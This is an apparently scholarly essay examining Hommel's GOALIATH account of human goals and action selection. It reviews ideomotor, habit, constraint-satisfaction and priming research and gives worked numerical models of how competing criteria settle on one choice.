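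In principle, any feature code can serve as a criterion if it is active enough. Other theorists, such as Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen, place goals in a special system in the prefrontal cortex. John Anderson's computer models of thinking keep the current goal in a limited-capacity store. Hommel accepts that arbitrary instructions may need such support, because nothing else in a participant's life keeps "press left for green" active. He thinks hunger and long-standing interests need much less. If he is right, researchers who use arbitrary tasks are mostly studying the part of action control that people use least outside the laboratory.

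### Why Hommel finds no single goal

Suppose a woman is hungry and would also like company. The criteria "hunger-reducing" and "socially interactive" are both active, and she invites her friends to dinner. Hommel doubts that there is a clear way to tell whether she still has two goals or has merged them into one. Each criterion affects her choice according to how active it is, regardless of how it relates to the other. One can call the whole active set her goal, but he regards it as a patchwork whose parts may conflict.

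Hommel also argues from the success of rival theories. Different researchers have found evidence that people choose the action that takes the least effort, the one that lets them learn most about their surroundings, or the most rational one. The same action won't always meet all three criteria, so Hommel infers that each describes one factor in the choice.

The mechanism is compatible with coherent goals as well as composite ones. If all of a traveller's active criteria came from her plan to catch a train, the same four steps would take place, and her goal would be coherent. Hommel's conclusion that goals are composites therefore depends on experiments showing that criteria from unrelated sources are active together.

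The mechanism doesn't rule out a hierarchy either. In 2017, Hommel and Wiers wrote of "the hierarchical nature of goals", with some goals lasting seconds and others years, and used this hierarchy to explain why nearly every action conflicts with some other goal. In 2021, Hommel rejected such hierarchies but kept essentially the same cup example. It seems one can accept event files and selection criteria and hold either view of how goals fit together.

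### Do people choose movements by their effects?

Event files have more direct evidence. In 2001 Birgit Elsner and Hommel had participants choose freely between a left and a right key until they had made 200 valid presses. One key always produced a high tone and the other a low tone. Some participants then had to respond to each tone with the key that had produced it, and others with the opposite key. Those who kept the original pairing performed better.

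In three further experiments, participants could press either key when they heard a tone, and more than half the time they chose the key that had previously produced that tone. The link they had learned from key to tone therefore also worked from tone to key. Ideomotor theory depends on this backward link, because anticipating an effect has to lead to the movement that causes it.

Kunde studied how anticipating an effect, rather than hearing a tone, influences action. In one experiment, a coloured patch told participants which of four keys in a row to press, and each press lit up one of four boxes on a screen, either in the same position as the key or two positions away. Participants responded faster and more accurately when the positions matched. Together, the two designs show that people learn the effects of their movements and that expecting an effect influences how they respond, but they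 don't rule out other ways of selecting a movement.

There also seem to be limits to what people learn. Watson and colleagues (2015) found no preference for the matching key when they used four effects instead of two, and everyday actions have far more effects than that. Several experiments had found learned links after free choices but not when a stimulus dictated each response, which raised the question of whether the links exist only when people choose freely. *Learning at any rate* (2011) compared the two kinds of training to separate learning the links from using them. The links seem to be easier to detect when people choose freely in the test.

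GOALIATH also requires fairly abstract codes. A criterion such as "edible" has to fit both bread and apples, and Hommel and Wiers mention "do something good" as well. The evidence for such codes is mixed. In 2003, Hommel and colleagues found that people who had produced the word "chair" by pressing a key also linked that key to "furniture". But Földes and colleagues (2018) had people say a German word, such as "Schwein", and then hear its English translation, "pig". The matching meaning gave them no advantage, although a matching word in the same language did. They seem to have anticipated the word's sound, not its meaning. Criteria made of sounds and positions could select a key press, but it's hard to see how they could select an action like having dinner with friends.

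### The objection from causal beliefs

Ruud Custers (2023) argued that experiments like Elsner and Hommel's have another explanation. According to Hommel and Eder's reply, he thinks participants form beliefs such as "this key makes that sound" and combine them into a model of what causes what. He accepts that learned associations could link a movement to how it feels, because that relation hardly changes. But the same keystroke produces a letter at a computer, a note at a piano and a ring at a front door, so he doubts that fixed associations could link a keystroke to its effects.

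Hommel and Eder answer that an event file includes its context, so one movement can have different effects in different places. Files also need not be rigid or slow to form, since people can learn an effect from a single occurrence, by imitation or by being told about it. They accuse Custers of attacking a straw man when he ties ideomotor theory to Hebbian learning, in which repeated joint activity strengthens a connection. The accusation is a little unfair because Hommel had himself used Hebbian learning to explain how hunger becomes linked to criteria, although he did not say that all event files form this way.

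Hommel and Eder's best argument is that if a woman believes the left key produces a high tone, hearing that tone makes her more likely to press the key. Her belief doesn't imply that she should press it when she hears the tone. If the belief works in both directions, it begins to look like an association. Custers could answer that participants reuse what they have learned as a rule of thumb, without deducing anything, and Hommel and Eder accept that participants sometimes adopt strategies to make the task easier.

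However, a strategy is a poor explanation for some other findings. Effects still prime actions when they appear too briefly for people to notice and when people are busy with a demanding second task. They also prime actions in infants and animals. Hommel and Eder also cite completely paralysed patients who could answer factual questions through a brain-computer interface but seemed unable to produce voluntary actions. This evidence is weaker, because such severe illness changes much more than the ability to anticipate effects.

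Stimuli that resemble an action's effect can prime the action even when the effect is a painful electric shock. Hommel and Eder point out that people have no reason to use their knowledge of the shock to prime the action. The finding also shows that an active effect code is not yet a goal, because it can push people towards an outcome they don't want.

Some ideomotor theorists now describe the outcome as a change from the present state to a wanted one. A person who wants light forms a plan to press the switch if the room is dark, but not if it is already lit. This brings desire back into the theory by adding the comparison between present and desired states that Miller, Galanter and Pribram had already put into their loop.

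### Curiosity as a criterion nobody asked for

If criteria from unrelated sources are active together, participants in an experiment should be following other criteria besides their instructions. Frings, Merz and Hommel (2019), in *The impact of stimulus uncertainty on attentional control*, tested whether curiosity is one of them. They reasoned that people attend to whatever they can't predict, even when it is irrelevant to their task.

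In their first experiment, they analysed data from 31 students who responded to the middle letter in a row of five. The students pressed one mouse button for D or F and the other for J or K. They were supposed to ignore the outer letters, which were sometimes ones assigned to the wrong button. The middle letter was always lime green. The outer letters were either lime green or red, and their colour stayed the same throughout some blocks and varied unpredictably in others. Their colour was unrelated to which button was correct.

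Students took 574 milliseconds on average when the outer letters were identical to the middle one and 636 when they called for the other button, a compatibility effect of 62 milliseconds. The effect was smaller when the outer letters were red, presumably because they were easier to ignore. Colour made more difference to the effect when the colour was unpredictable, which was the new finding. Frings and colleagues concluded that uncertainty had drawn attention to colour.

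A second experiment, with data from 30 students, produced the same pattern. The students saw a distracting rectangle and then reported the colour of a second one. The distracting rectangle appeared either in the same place as the second or above and below it. Location was the irrelevant feature, and it too mattered more when the students couldn't predict it.

Hommel cites these experiments, along with a study that was then unpublished, as evidence of a drastic drop in the influence of irrelevant information, but they support a narrower claim. The experiments made it predictable whether the distractor shared the target's colour or place, but not which response it suggested. Predictability also did not always reduce interference. In the first experiment, conflicting letters raised the error rate by 3.33 percentage points when their colour was predictable and by 1.13 when it was not.

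Differences in concentration could also explain the pattern. Students could have concentrated harder when they knew that a whole block would contain the more distracting green letters, and relaxed when they knew it would contain red ones. Colour would then make less difference in predictable blocks, whether or not anyone was curious. Still, Frings and colleagues used the idea of curiosity to predict the pattern in advance, and the pattern is hard to explain if the instructions alone determined what the students attended to.

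### Is habit a separate route?

Many psychologists would explain such distractions differently. They hold that some actions are guided by goals, while others are well-practised responses that a stimulus triggers whether or not the person wants the result. Hommel (2019), in *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control*, traces the idea to Narziss Ach's early twentieth-century experiments. Ach had people practise answering nonsense syllables with rhymes, such as "zup" with "tup", then asked them to rearrange the letters, turning "zup" into "puz". They were slower and made more errors than with new syllables, and Ach took this difference as a measure of the willpower needed to overcome the habit.

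Lewin soon found that 300 repetitions could have no effect, while very few were sometimes enough to disrupt an intention. He concluded that a habit interferes only if it fits into what the person is currently trying to do. Someone concentrating on opening a door by pushing the handle up will manage it, even after pushing thousands of handles down. If she is on her way to fetch a glass of water, she may well push it down out of habit.

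When a light appears on the left, people tend to prepare a response with the left hand, even if the light's position is irrelevant. Valle-Inclán and Redondo (1998) recorded this preparation in the brain's electrical activity when participants already knew which colour required which hand, but not when they learned the rule only after the light had appeared. If the light alone triggered the preparation, it should have occurred in both cases.

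These results are strong evidence against habits that work without any goal, but weaker evidence against a habit system that needs a task to activate it. Defenders of such a system also cite the satiation test, which applies Heyes and Dickinson's desire criterion. People eat as much popcorn as they like and are then offered more. Anyone who still reaches for it is supposedly acting from habit, because they no longer want it.

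Hommel replies that people eat popcorn for many reasons, including its smell, its texture, the company and having something to do, and that a full stomach removes only one of them. He also asks why a full person who sees popcorn eats it instead of putting it away or sweeping it off the table, which she has also done many times. A simple link between stimulus and response would not determine which of these actions she takes. His reply is a good objection to the popcorn test but a weaker one to the vending-machine test, where participants would have had few reasons besides the credits to prefer an outcome.

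In 2011 Neal and colleagues found that people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema went on eating it there even when it was stale and they said they disliked it, but not in a room where they watched music videos. A habit theorist can say that the cinema triggered the eating, while Hommel can say that the cinema is part of the event file. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but in both the setting plays a role that has little to do with wanting popcorn.

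Addiction is an awkward case for the two-route view. Hommel and Wiers point out that a person who takes a drug usually expects a high and wants it, which satisfies both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. Researchers often treat addiction as habitual because people continue despite the harm, but if the person also wants to be healthy, the drug taking still serves one of two conflicting goals.

Hommel and Wiers are less convincing about the brain evidence. Studies have found that goal-guided and stimulus-driven behaviour involve partly different networks. Hommel and Wiers reply that different motives would also involve different regions, so a difference in brain activity need not mean a different kind of control. That is true, but it leaves open what brain evidence would persuade them that there are two routes.

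On the single-route account, practice matters because it makes actions fast and easy. A practised action has an advantage when "fast" or "easy" is among the criteria, and Hommel expects that advantage to disappear when accuracy is the only criterion. He also claims that no systematic evidence shows that the amount of practice predicts which action people choose. The diaries of action slips make this hard to accept, since people slip from a rare task into a frequent one more often than the reverse. The person who put on gardening clothes on the way to the car was not choosing a fast or easy way to reach it. Hommel could say that the back porch activated the file for gardening, but then the surroundings selected the action, much as a habit theorist would expect.

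### Could criteria explain any behaviour?

The gardening jacket also shows how easily a researcher could rescue the theory. If an action doesn't fit the known criteria, the researcher can always suppose another, such as a wish to be warm. Hommel raises this objection and names two results that would count against the theory. The first is that people say "red" when they see the word, even if they have no task or their task involves neither reading nor colours. The second is that making novelty more or less relevant to people's tasks has no effect at all on how they process novel information.

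These risks are real, but mainly in the dispute with strict theories of automatic behaviour. Someone who believes in a coherent goal hierarchy would also expect people not to read words aloud for no reason. To test whether a composite of criteria selects actions, researchers have to specify a criterion before they observe the behaviour, and it has to come from a source unrelated to the task. Frings and colleagues came close to this by making colour unpredictable and deriving their prediction from curiosity. A more direct test would activate a single criterion, such as "fast", in one task and measure whether people then hurry through an unrelated one.

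## How competing criteria settle on one action

Hommel calls the selection of an action a multiple-constraint-satisfaction process, in which a person settles on the option that best meets many weighted demands, even if it meets none of them in full. But he describes the competition between event files only in words, without specifying how much each criterion counts or how the competition ends. These details matter because only some versions of the competition lead to the same choices as adding up the advantages of each option.

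### A small model of the competition

In Hommel's example of the hungry woman who invites her friends to dinner, suppose that she has three criteria: hunger, company and ease. Each has a weight, which stands for how active it is, and each option matches each criterion to some degree between 0 and 1. The input to option i is the sum, over all the criteria, of weight times match:

I_i = Σ_k w_k m_ik

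Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and m_ik is how well option i matches it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Hunger (weight 0.5) | Company (weight 0.4) | Ease (weight 0.3) | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Cinema with friends | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Cooking for friends | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.93 |

The options also inhibit one another. The activation of an option, x_i, is its input minus a share of its rivals' activation, and it cannot fall below zero:

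x_i = max(0, I_i − β Σ_{j≠i} x_j)

The number β sets the strength of the inhibition. A change in one option's activation affects all the others, so the model updates the options in turn, again and again, until nothing changes. (If all three started at zero and updated at the same moment, they would alternate for ever between their full inputs and zero.) With β = 0.9, and eating alone updating first, the activations develop like this:

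| Round | Eating alone | Cinema with friends | Cooking for friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Eating alone leads at first only because it updates first. By the sixth round, cooking for friends inhibits eating alone by 0.9 × 0.93 = 0.84, which is more than eating alone's input of 0.74, so it cannot recover.

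No update ever raises the following quantity, which modellers call the energy by analogy with physics:

E = ½ Σ_i x_i² + β Σ_{i<j} x_i x_j − Σ_i I_i x_i

The first term keeps activations from growing without limit, the middle term raises the energy when rivals are active together, and the last term lowers it when well-matching options are active. If the rivals' activations stay fixed, the energy is a parabola in x_i, and the update rule sets x_i to the value that minimizes it, or to zero if that value is negative. When only one option is active, the energy is −I_i²/2, which is −0.43 for cooking for friends and −0.27 for eating alone.

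When β is below 1, the energy has only one low point, and the option with the largest input always ends up the most active. The woman then makes the same choice as someone who adds up the weighted criteria and picks the option with the highest total.

Changing a weight can change which option wins. If she has had an exhausting day and the weight of ease rises to 0.8, the inputs become 1.14 for eating alone, 0.96 for the cinema and 0.98 for cooking, so she eats alone. If a snack instead lowers the weight of hunger from 0.5 to 0.1, the inputs become 0.34 for eating alone, 0.61 for the cinema and 0.53 for cooking, so she goes to the cinema. Shifting weights can therefore produce the predictable differences between hungry and full people.

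Weaker inhibition produces a less decisive outcome. With β = 0.5 and the original weights, the final activations are 0.34, 0.08 and 0.72, so eating alone remains possible. This resembles the flexible state that Hommel and Wiers describe.

### When the starting point matters

With strong inhibition, the model's choice can depend on which option the woman considers first, which cannot happen with a weighted sum. Suppose β is 1.5, the weights are the original ones, and she has already been thinking about eating alone, so that option's activation is 0.74 and the others are at zero. Cooking for friends now receives 0.93 − 1.5 × 0.74 = −0.18, which is below zero, so it never becomes active. She eats alone, although cooking for friends meets her criteria better. If she had started by thinking about cooking for friends, she would have cooked. The energy now has two low points, and the model stops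 at whichever it reaches first.

In general, a rival cannot displace an active option if β is larger than the rival's input divided by the active option's input. If eating alone is active and cooking for friends is the rival, this ratio is 0.93 / 0.74, or about 1.26. If the cinema is active instead, the ratio is about 1.52, so at β = 1.5 cooking for friends would slowly displace it.

Two people with the same criteria and the same options could therefore act differently because of what each was considering a minute earlier. A weighted sum cannot produce this effect because it depends only on the present weights and matches. But this persistence would not show that someone's goal is a composite. The arithmetic would be the same if all three inputs came from a single criterion, such as cost. A person who added up the criteria and then subtracted a penalty for changing plans could be just as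 persistent.

### Means that serve several goals

The model also predicts that an extra criterion can reduce the number of acceptable options. If hunger is the only criterion, with a weight of 0.5, eating alone and cooking for friends both have an input of 0.5, so both are acceptable. When company becomes active with a weight of 0.4, eating alone stays at 0.5 but cooking for friends rises to 0.9. With β = 0.9, cooking for friends then inhibits eating alone by 0.81, which is enough to eliminate eating alone.

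In 2011 Catalina Köpetz and colleagues found a similar narrowing in people. Participants with several goals in mind accepted fewer means to the goal they were pursuing, and favoured means that also served their other goals or at least did not hinder them.

This counts against the claim that only one goal is active at a time, because inactive goals should not affect whether a person accepts a particular means. But it does not show that the goals have unrelated sources, because a traveller whose aims all came from one holiday plan would also reject a cheap train that arrived after the hotel had closed.

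### Networks in which the goals change too

In the small model, influence runs only from the criteria to the options. Psychologists have also built networks, called parallel constraint satisfaction networks, in which activation flows both ways. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, list earlier uses of them to explain how people recognise words, form impressions of others and decide legal cases.

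In 1995 Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram used such a network to choose between plans. In one example, a decision theorist has a job offer from another university. His basic goals are scientific understanding, his happiness and his family's happiness, all equally strong. Moving would bring prestige, money, excitement and better intellectual company, while staying would be more comfortable for him and his family. The network accepted the move. When his comfort and his family's comfort also counted as basic goals, it favoured staying. The goals changed in importance as the network settled. His comfort ended up with little activation because it was hard to combine with excitement, which fitted the move. The example is fictional, so it shows what such a network can do but doesn't test whether people decide this way.

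Glöckner and Betsch developed a network of this type that makes predictions about experiments. It has a unit for each option and for each cue, a piece of evidence about the options. All links between cues and options work in both directions. Activations range from −1 to 1 and change at each step as follows:

a_i(t+1) = (1 − d) a_i(t) + n_i(t) (1 − a_i(t)), if n_i(t) ≥ 0

a_i(t+1) = (1 − d) a_i(t) + n_i(t) (a_i(t) + 1), if n_i(t) < 0

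Here n_i is the weighted sum of the activations reaching unit i, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.05. Positive input pushes a unit towards 1, and negative input towards −1. When people choose according to their preferences, goals replace cues.

Because the links are two-way, the leading option strengthens the cues that support it and weakens those that oppose it. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, contrast this with simple rules of thumb, in which a person's opinion of a cue stays the same throughout the decision. In an experiment that Glöckner and Betsch describe, participants rated how well facts such as having a university predict a city's size. Their ratings of the same facts shifted after they thought about which of two cities was larger, without deciding.

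If criteria behave like cues, that would be a problem for Hommel's view that a criterion's influence depends on how active it is, not on how it relates to the others. In a two-way network, company would matter more to the woman, and ease less, as dinner with friends became the leading option. Criteria with unrelated sources would become more coherent during the decision. Dan Simon and colleagues have also reported such shifts in preference-based choices. The shifts usually disappear after a while, so they would not give the woman a lasting hierarchy of goals.

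### How well the networks fit people's choices

Researchers test the network by comparing it with simpler rules. A person using the weighted additive rule calculates a weighted total for each option, step by step. With the take-the-best rule, the person looks only at the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options. In Glöckner and Betsch's experiments, participants used three or six cues to judge which of two cities was larger. Most chose as if they had weighted and combined all the cues, and even with six cues the median decision took less than three seconds.

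That seems too fast for working out totals one step at a time. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026) points out that a network can compute a weighted average without many separate steps. In *Fast and effective*, 26 people were similarly fast when they each made 600 choices between job candidates described on three to five dimensions. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The weighted additive rule best described 59% of them, and take-the-best 29%. Glöckner and Bröder (2014) report in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions* that the network described 77.5% of participants in an earlier experiment better than rules like take-the-best did.

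The most detailed comparison is by Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. Their 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using the predictions of four experts whose past accuracy was shown. Participants asked to decide quickly and intuitively took 5.6 seconds per choice on average, while those asked to take their time took 9.2 seconds.

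Each rule predicted more than 80% of the choices, so Forst and Glöckner also used decision times and confidence ratings to tell the rules apart. On all three measures together, the network best described 59% of participants, the weighted additive rule 28% and simpler rules 13%. These shares did not differ reliably between the two groups.

Decision times were the main evidence against step-by-step addition. Participants were slower when the evidence did not clearly favour one stock, as the network predicts. Adding up the experts' weighted predictions should have taken about the same time on every decision, because there were always four experts. For individual participants, predicted and actual times correlated only modestly, at 0.25 on average. The weighted additive rule also predicted confidence slightly better than the network did.

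These experiments support the idea that people can settle many weighted demands at once. They are weaker evidence for GOALIATH because participants had a single goal, such as picking the better stock, and the demands were pieces of evidence about how to achieve it. Even a person with one perfectly coherent goal would have to combine evidence in some similar way.

An experiment with mazes comes closer to action planning. *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* (2022) explains people's choice of path as the result of weighing several constraints at once, some immediate and some further ahead. Participants adjusted the weights towards the optimal values but did not reach them, and irrelevant factors biased their choices. This weighing produced choices close to those someone would make by dividing the maze into subgoals, so sensible choices of path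 are weak evidence that a person has represented the subgoals.

### Using one criterion at a time

Several criteria can also guide a choice without being weighed against each other. In Amos Tversky's 1972 elimination-by-aspects model, a person picks a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this with other features until one option is left.

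To apply this to the woman's evening, we can count an option as having a feature if its match is at least 0.5. Eating alone then offers food and ease, the cinema offers company and ease, and cooking for friends offers food and company. Hunger comes up first with a probability of 0.5 / 1.2, or 42%, and eliminates the cinema. She then cooks for friends if company (0.4) comes up next and eats alone if ease (0.3) does, so she cooks four times out of seven. Over all possible orders, she cooks for friends about 45% of the time, eats alone 32% and goes to the cinema 24%. Whenever ease comes up first, it eliminates cooking for friends, however well that option meets the other two criteria.

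On Hommel's account, by contrast, good matches on other criteria can always offset a poor match on one. The results for take-the-best give some idea of how common elimination is, because take-the-best also lets a single feature decide, although it always starts with the most reliable one. This strategy best described 10% of participants in Forst and Glöckner's experiment and 29% in *Fast and effective*. Some people in some tasks may therefore have several criteria but use them one after another.

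### Dividing time between goals

In 2010, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues proposed a model of how people divide their time between goals they cannot pursue together, which the models described so far do not explain. In it, the pull of a goal depends on how far the person is from reaching it, multiplied by how likely they think it is that there will be enough time.

Suppose a student has ten maths problems and four history questions left, and each takes two minutes. With 40 minutes to go, she can finish both, and she favours maths because more of it remains. If she has still done nothing with ten minutes left, she can't finish maths, so she turns to history, which needs eight. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches an experiment by Aaron Schmidt and Richard DeShon. Their participants tended to work on the task that was further behind at first and on the other one near the deadline,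 and the model reproduced this switch.

Timothy Ballard, Vancouver and colleagues later added a process in which people consider possible consequences moment by moment until they prefer one option strongly enough. In these models, each goal is a definite target with its own measure of progress, like the desired state in a test-operate-test-exit loop. People can therefore have several goals at once and switch between them sensibly even if each goal is perfectly coherent.

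An unmet target can affect choices even when no other target competes with it. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule for someone who wants a result that is good enough. The rule subtracts the target from each action's average reward, multiplies the result by that action's share of past attempts, and selects the action with the highest value. Suppose someone wants a slot machine that pays out on 70% of plays. Machine A has paid out on 60% of 80 plays and machine B on 50% of 20 plays. Their values are 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.04, so the rule selects B despite its worse record. If A had paid out on 80% of its plays, its value would be 0.08 and the rule would select A.

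Shinriki and colleagues tested the rule in simulations, not on people, but it is another case where a choice depends on history even though only one criterion is involved.

### Can one principle do all the weighing?

Hommel extends his argument against explaining action by a single principle, such as least effort or most information, to the economic theory that people maximise reward. In his view, strong evidence for a principle makes it more likely that the principle influences action, but not that it is the only one that does.

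A single principle could include all these criteria. A person might maximise a total in which reward counts for an action, effort counts against it and information has a value of its own. The small model works this way when β is below 1, since it selects the option with the highest total. If the woman's choices are consistent enough, a utility function could describe them even though she has three separate criteria.

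Hommel discusses a version of this reply, using experiments in which participants repeatedly choose between gambling machines. One could say that their real goal is the highest payoff and that staying with a machine or switching is a subordinate decision. Hommel objects that participants in any dull experiment also have to decide whether a few course credits are worth an afternoon of their time. But a defender of the single principle can count the value of the afternoon as part of the payoff.

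The reply makes the principle much less informative than the risky prediction that people minimise effort. Saying that people maximise some combination of reward, effort, information and free time predicts very little until someone fixes the weights, and those may change with circumstances, such as when a taxi is due or a friend calls. Hommel's composites also predict little without weights.

The small model's energy never rises as it updates, whatever the criteria are and wherever they come from. The energy function therefore describes how the competition ends, not what the woman wants, so it does not settle the dispute either. Glöckner and Betsch make a similar distinction. They propose that people make all decisions by a single rule, finding the most consistent interpretation of the available information, but warn that a highly consistent interpretation can still be badly wrong.

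Hommel also doubts that evolution would have produced a single guiding principle. Evolution eliminates the least fit without optimising a species, and it depends on variation between individuals. This argument is weaker, because people could all maximise the same kind of total and still vary a great deal if they weighted its parts differently.

### Which parts of GOALIATH exist as a working model

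The most relevant working model is HiTEC, a network based on the Theory of Event Coding, the broader account of perception and action from which GOALIATH takes its event files. Haazebroek, Raffone and Hommel (2016), in *HiTEC*, describe four kinds of units. Sensory units respond to stimuli, and motor units stand for movements. Between them are feature units, such as "left", which represent both where a stimulus is and where a response takes place. Task units link features according to the instructions. For example, "when you hear a high tone, press the left key" becomes a link from "high" to a task unit, and from there to "left" and "key". The activation of each unit changes as follows:

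A_i(t+1) = (1 − d) A_i(t) + γ [E_i (1 − A_i(t)) + H_i A_i(t)]

E_i is the excitation reaching the unit, and H_i is the inhibition, which is negative. The constant d sets how fast activation decays, and γ sets how strongly input affects it. Units of the same kind inhibit one another, so usually only one stays highly active, much as in the example of the woman's evening. When a motor unit reaches a threshold, the network responds, and the number of cycles it took serves as its reaction time.

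The computational model HiTEC learns the effects of its movements in 20 practice trials. In a simulation of Elsner and Hommel's experiment with keys and tones, it responded in 29.3 cycles on average when the correct key for each tone was the one that had produced it, and in 38.5 when it was the other key. In another simulation, a tone sounded on the left or right, but only its pitch determined the correct key. HiTEC responded in 19 cycles when the tone was on the same side as the correct key and in 38.5 when it was on the other side, because the tone's location activated the "left" or "right" unit also used for responses on that side. People show the same pattern, known as the Simon effect.

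HiTEC also produced a Stroop effect, with the same averages of 19 and 38.5 cycles. The two networks differ only in the labels on their units, so this result adds little independent support.

The simulation most relevant to selection criteria models an experiment that Hommel published in 1993. Participants again responded to the pitch of a tone by pressing a key on the left or right, but each key press also flashed a light on the opposite side. Hommel told one group to press the keys and another to flash the lights, though both groups made the same movements. The first group was faster when the tone was on the same side as the key, and the second when it was on the same side as the light. Haazebroek and colleagues reproduced this reversal by changing only whether the task units were linked to "key" or to "light". With the key instruction, the network took 21.5 cycles when tone and key were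 on the same side and 39.4 when they were on opposite sides. With the light instruction, it took 38.3 and 21.0 cycles respectively. The human results were less symmetrical, perhaps partly because people also represent which hand they are using, which HiTEC does not.

HiTEC implements a good deal of GOALIATH. It learns links from effects to movements, uses those links to select movements, lets features compete and gives more influence to the features that the instructions mention. It does not compare an action's predicted effect with the actual one, which is the last step in Hommel's account. It also handles only one simple action at a time, and when presented with a red object and a blue one, it cannot represent which colour belongs to which object. Hommel cites a second model, by George Kachergis and colleagues, that handles sequences of actions, and *Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0* counts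 both models among the theory's successes.

HiTEC also lacks the parts of GOALIATH that the case for composite goals depends on. Haazebroek and colleagues set the links for each task by hand, and every task came from an experimenter's instructions. The network does not model hunger, curiosity, the need for company or commitments that outlast a task. To simulate the woman's evening, a modeller would have to add these and decide how strongly each one counts. Cooking for friends would also have to be among the options, because the competition can only select an action that is already available. In Glöckner and Betsch's theory, new options come from deliberate thought, which begins when no existing option fits the active goals well enough.

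## Whether single criteria can be activated by priming

HiTEC's criteria all came from an experimenter's instructions, but Hommel thinks some experiments have activated a single criterion, "fast", in people by priming them with an unrelated task. In priming, something a person has recently seen or done influences what they do next, usually without their noticing the connection.

Suppose a woman repeats a rapid speech aloud and then, in what she thinks is a separate study, sorts buttons faster than she otherwise would. Nobody has given her a reason to hurry over the buttons, and she can't be pursuing the goal of the first task, because sorting buttons doesn't help her repeat a speech. Hommel infers that the criterion "fast" has carried over, rather than a whole goal. If he is right, a criterion can influence an action without belonging to the goal that the action serves.

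The inference fails if the effect isn't real. It also fails if the first task left her with a small goal, such as getting things done quickly, because a whole goal would then have carried over.

### Concepts, ways of acting and goals

Hommel takes this evidence from the literature on process priming. Janiszewski and Wyer (2014), who reviewed a field of more than 12,000 articles, distinguish process priming, in which a way of doing something carries over, from content priming, in which an experience makes a particular idea easier to bring to mind. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes an early example of content priming by Srull and Wyer, in which people unscrambled sentences about hostile behaviour and then read about a man named Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous. They rated him as more hostile than people who had unscrambled neutral sentences did.

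In *The Effects of Past Behavior on Future Goal-Directed Activity*, Wyer, Xu and Shen describe how a behaviour in one situation can make a similar behaviour more likely in an unrelated one. Sometimes the person consciously decides how to reach an objective. In other cases the behaviour carries over automatically, and the person is unaware of any goal it serves or even of the behaviour itself. Only automatic carry-over would support Hommel's argument.

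A third possibility is that the earlier experience activates a goal. Albarracin (2008), in *Increasing and Decreasing Motor and Cognitive Output*, proposes that people can have goals as general as being active or being inactive. Like more specific goals, these should lead a person to find an available course of action that satisfies them. On this view, the woman sorting buttons might have acquired a very general goal, and the buttons happened to be her first opportunity to pursue it.

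*The Situated Inference Model* proposes that one process could produce changes in perception, behaviour and goal pursuit, because primes often only make related mental content more accessible. So a researcher can't tell from the prime alone whether it activated a concept, a way of acting or a goal, and has to look at how people behave afterwards.

### Rapid speech and fast animals

Hommel relies on two studies. In the first, by Shen, Wyer and Cai (2012), participants repeated a speech aloud as they heard it (shadowing). Those who had to talk rapidly were then faster at an unrelated task. This suits his argument fairly well, because the participants practised being fast and didn't merely read about it.

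A criterion is supposed to select actions, but a faster performance need not involve any selection. Talking rapidly might raise a person's heart rate or set a rhythm that lasts for a few minutes, so that they do everything a little faster. Shintel and Nusbaum ask whether hearing fast speech is enough to prime the idea of speed or a faster response, or whether the effect depends on something else. Someone who shadows a speech both hears and produces it, so a difference in later speed doesn't show which was responsible.

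In the second study, Aarts and Dijksterhuis primed people with the names of either very fast animals, such as the cheetah, or very slow ones, such as the turtle. Hommel's reference list gives their 2000 paper on habits, but the two animal experiments are in *Category activation effects in judgment and behaviour* (2002). In both experiments, participants then judged the speed of a person in a picture. The second experiment also measured how fast participants walked when they left the laboratory.

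The results were less simple than Hommel's summary suggests. When humans and animals did not seem comparable, people primed with fast animals judged the person to be faster and behaved faster themselves. When the two seemed comparable, both effects reversed. Aarts and Dijksterhuis had predicted that comparability would matter, because a person seems slow compared with a cheetah.

The reversal is hard to explain if reading "cheetah" activates "fast" as a criterion, because an active "fast" should favour fast actions whatever the reader thinks about animals. Hommel could answer that comparing oneself with a cheetah activates "slow" instead, but then the effect would depend on how people judge themselves, which involves much more than a leftover feature code.

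Another team later used the same method with 50 students, who read an invented article on how genetically similar humans and animals are. The students then decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. Those who had read about slow animals took 951 milliseconds on average, and those who had read about fast ones took 1,171. This agrees with the reversal, but the difference was barely statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time.

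### Hurrying in a driving simulator

The same team also ran an experiment that fits Hommel's argument better than either study he cites. Sixty-seven male students drove a simulated circuit, went to another laboratory for what they thought was a separate study, and then drove the circuit again. In the other laboratory, some completed as many join-the-dots puzzles as they could in five minutes, while others did up to six at their own pace.

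The students who had hurried through the puzzles cut their driving time by 68 seconds on average, while the others took 11 seconds longer than before. The hurried students also made slightly more driving errors than on their first drive, and the others made about four fewer.

Before doing the puzzles, some students had written down that they would drive only as fast as safety allowed, but they too drove much faster after hurrying. The effect disappeared only among students who had added a specific plan to slow down on entering a curve and accelerate on a straight road. A general goal therefore did not stop an unrelated task from influencing how students drove, which is what Hommel would expect.

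Still, the experimenters described the puzzles as priming the goal of being fast, and the design can't rule that out. A student who still wanted to be fast, as the puzzle instructions had asked, would drive the same way as one in whom only the feature "fast" was still active. The experiment also split its 67 students into six groups, so each average comes from about 11 people.

### Goals as independent competitors

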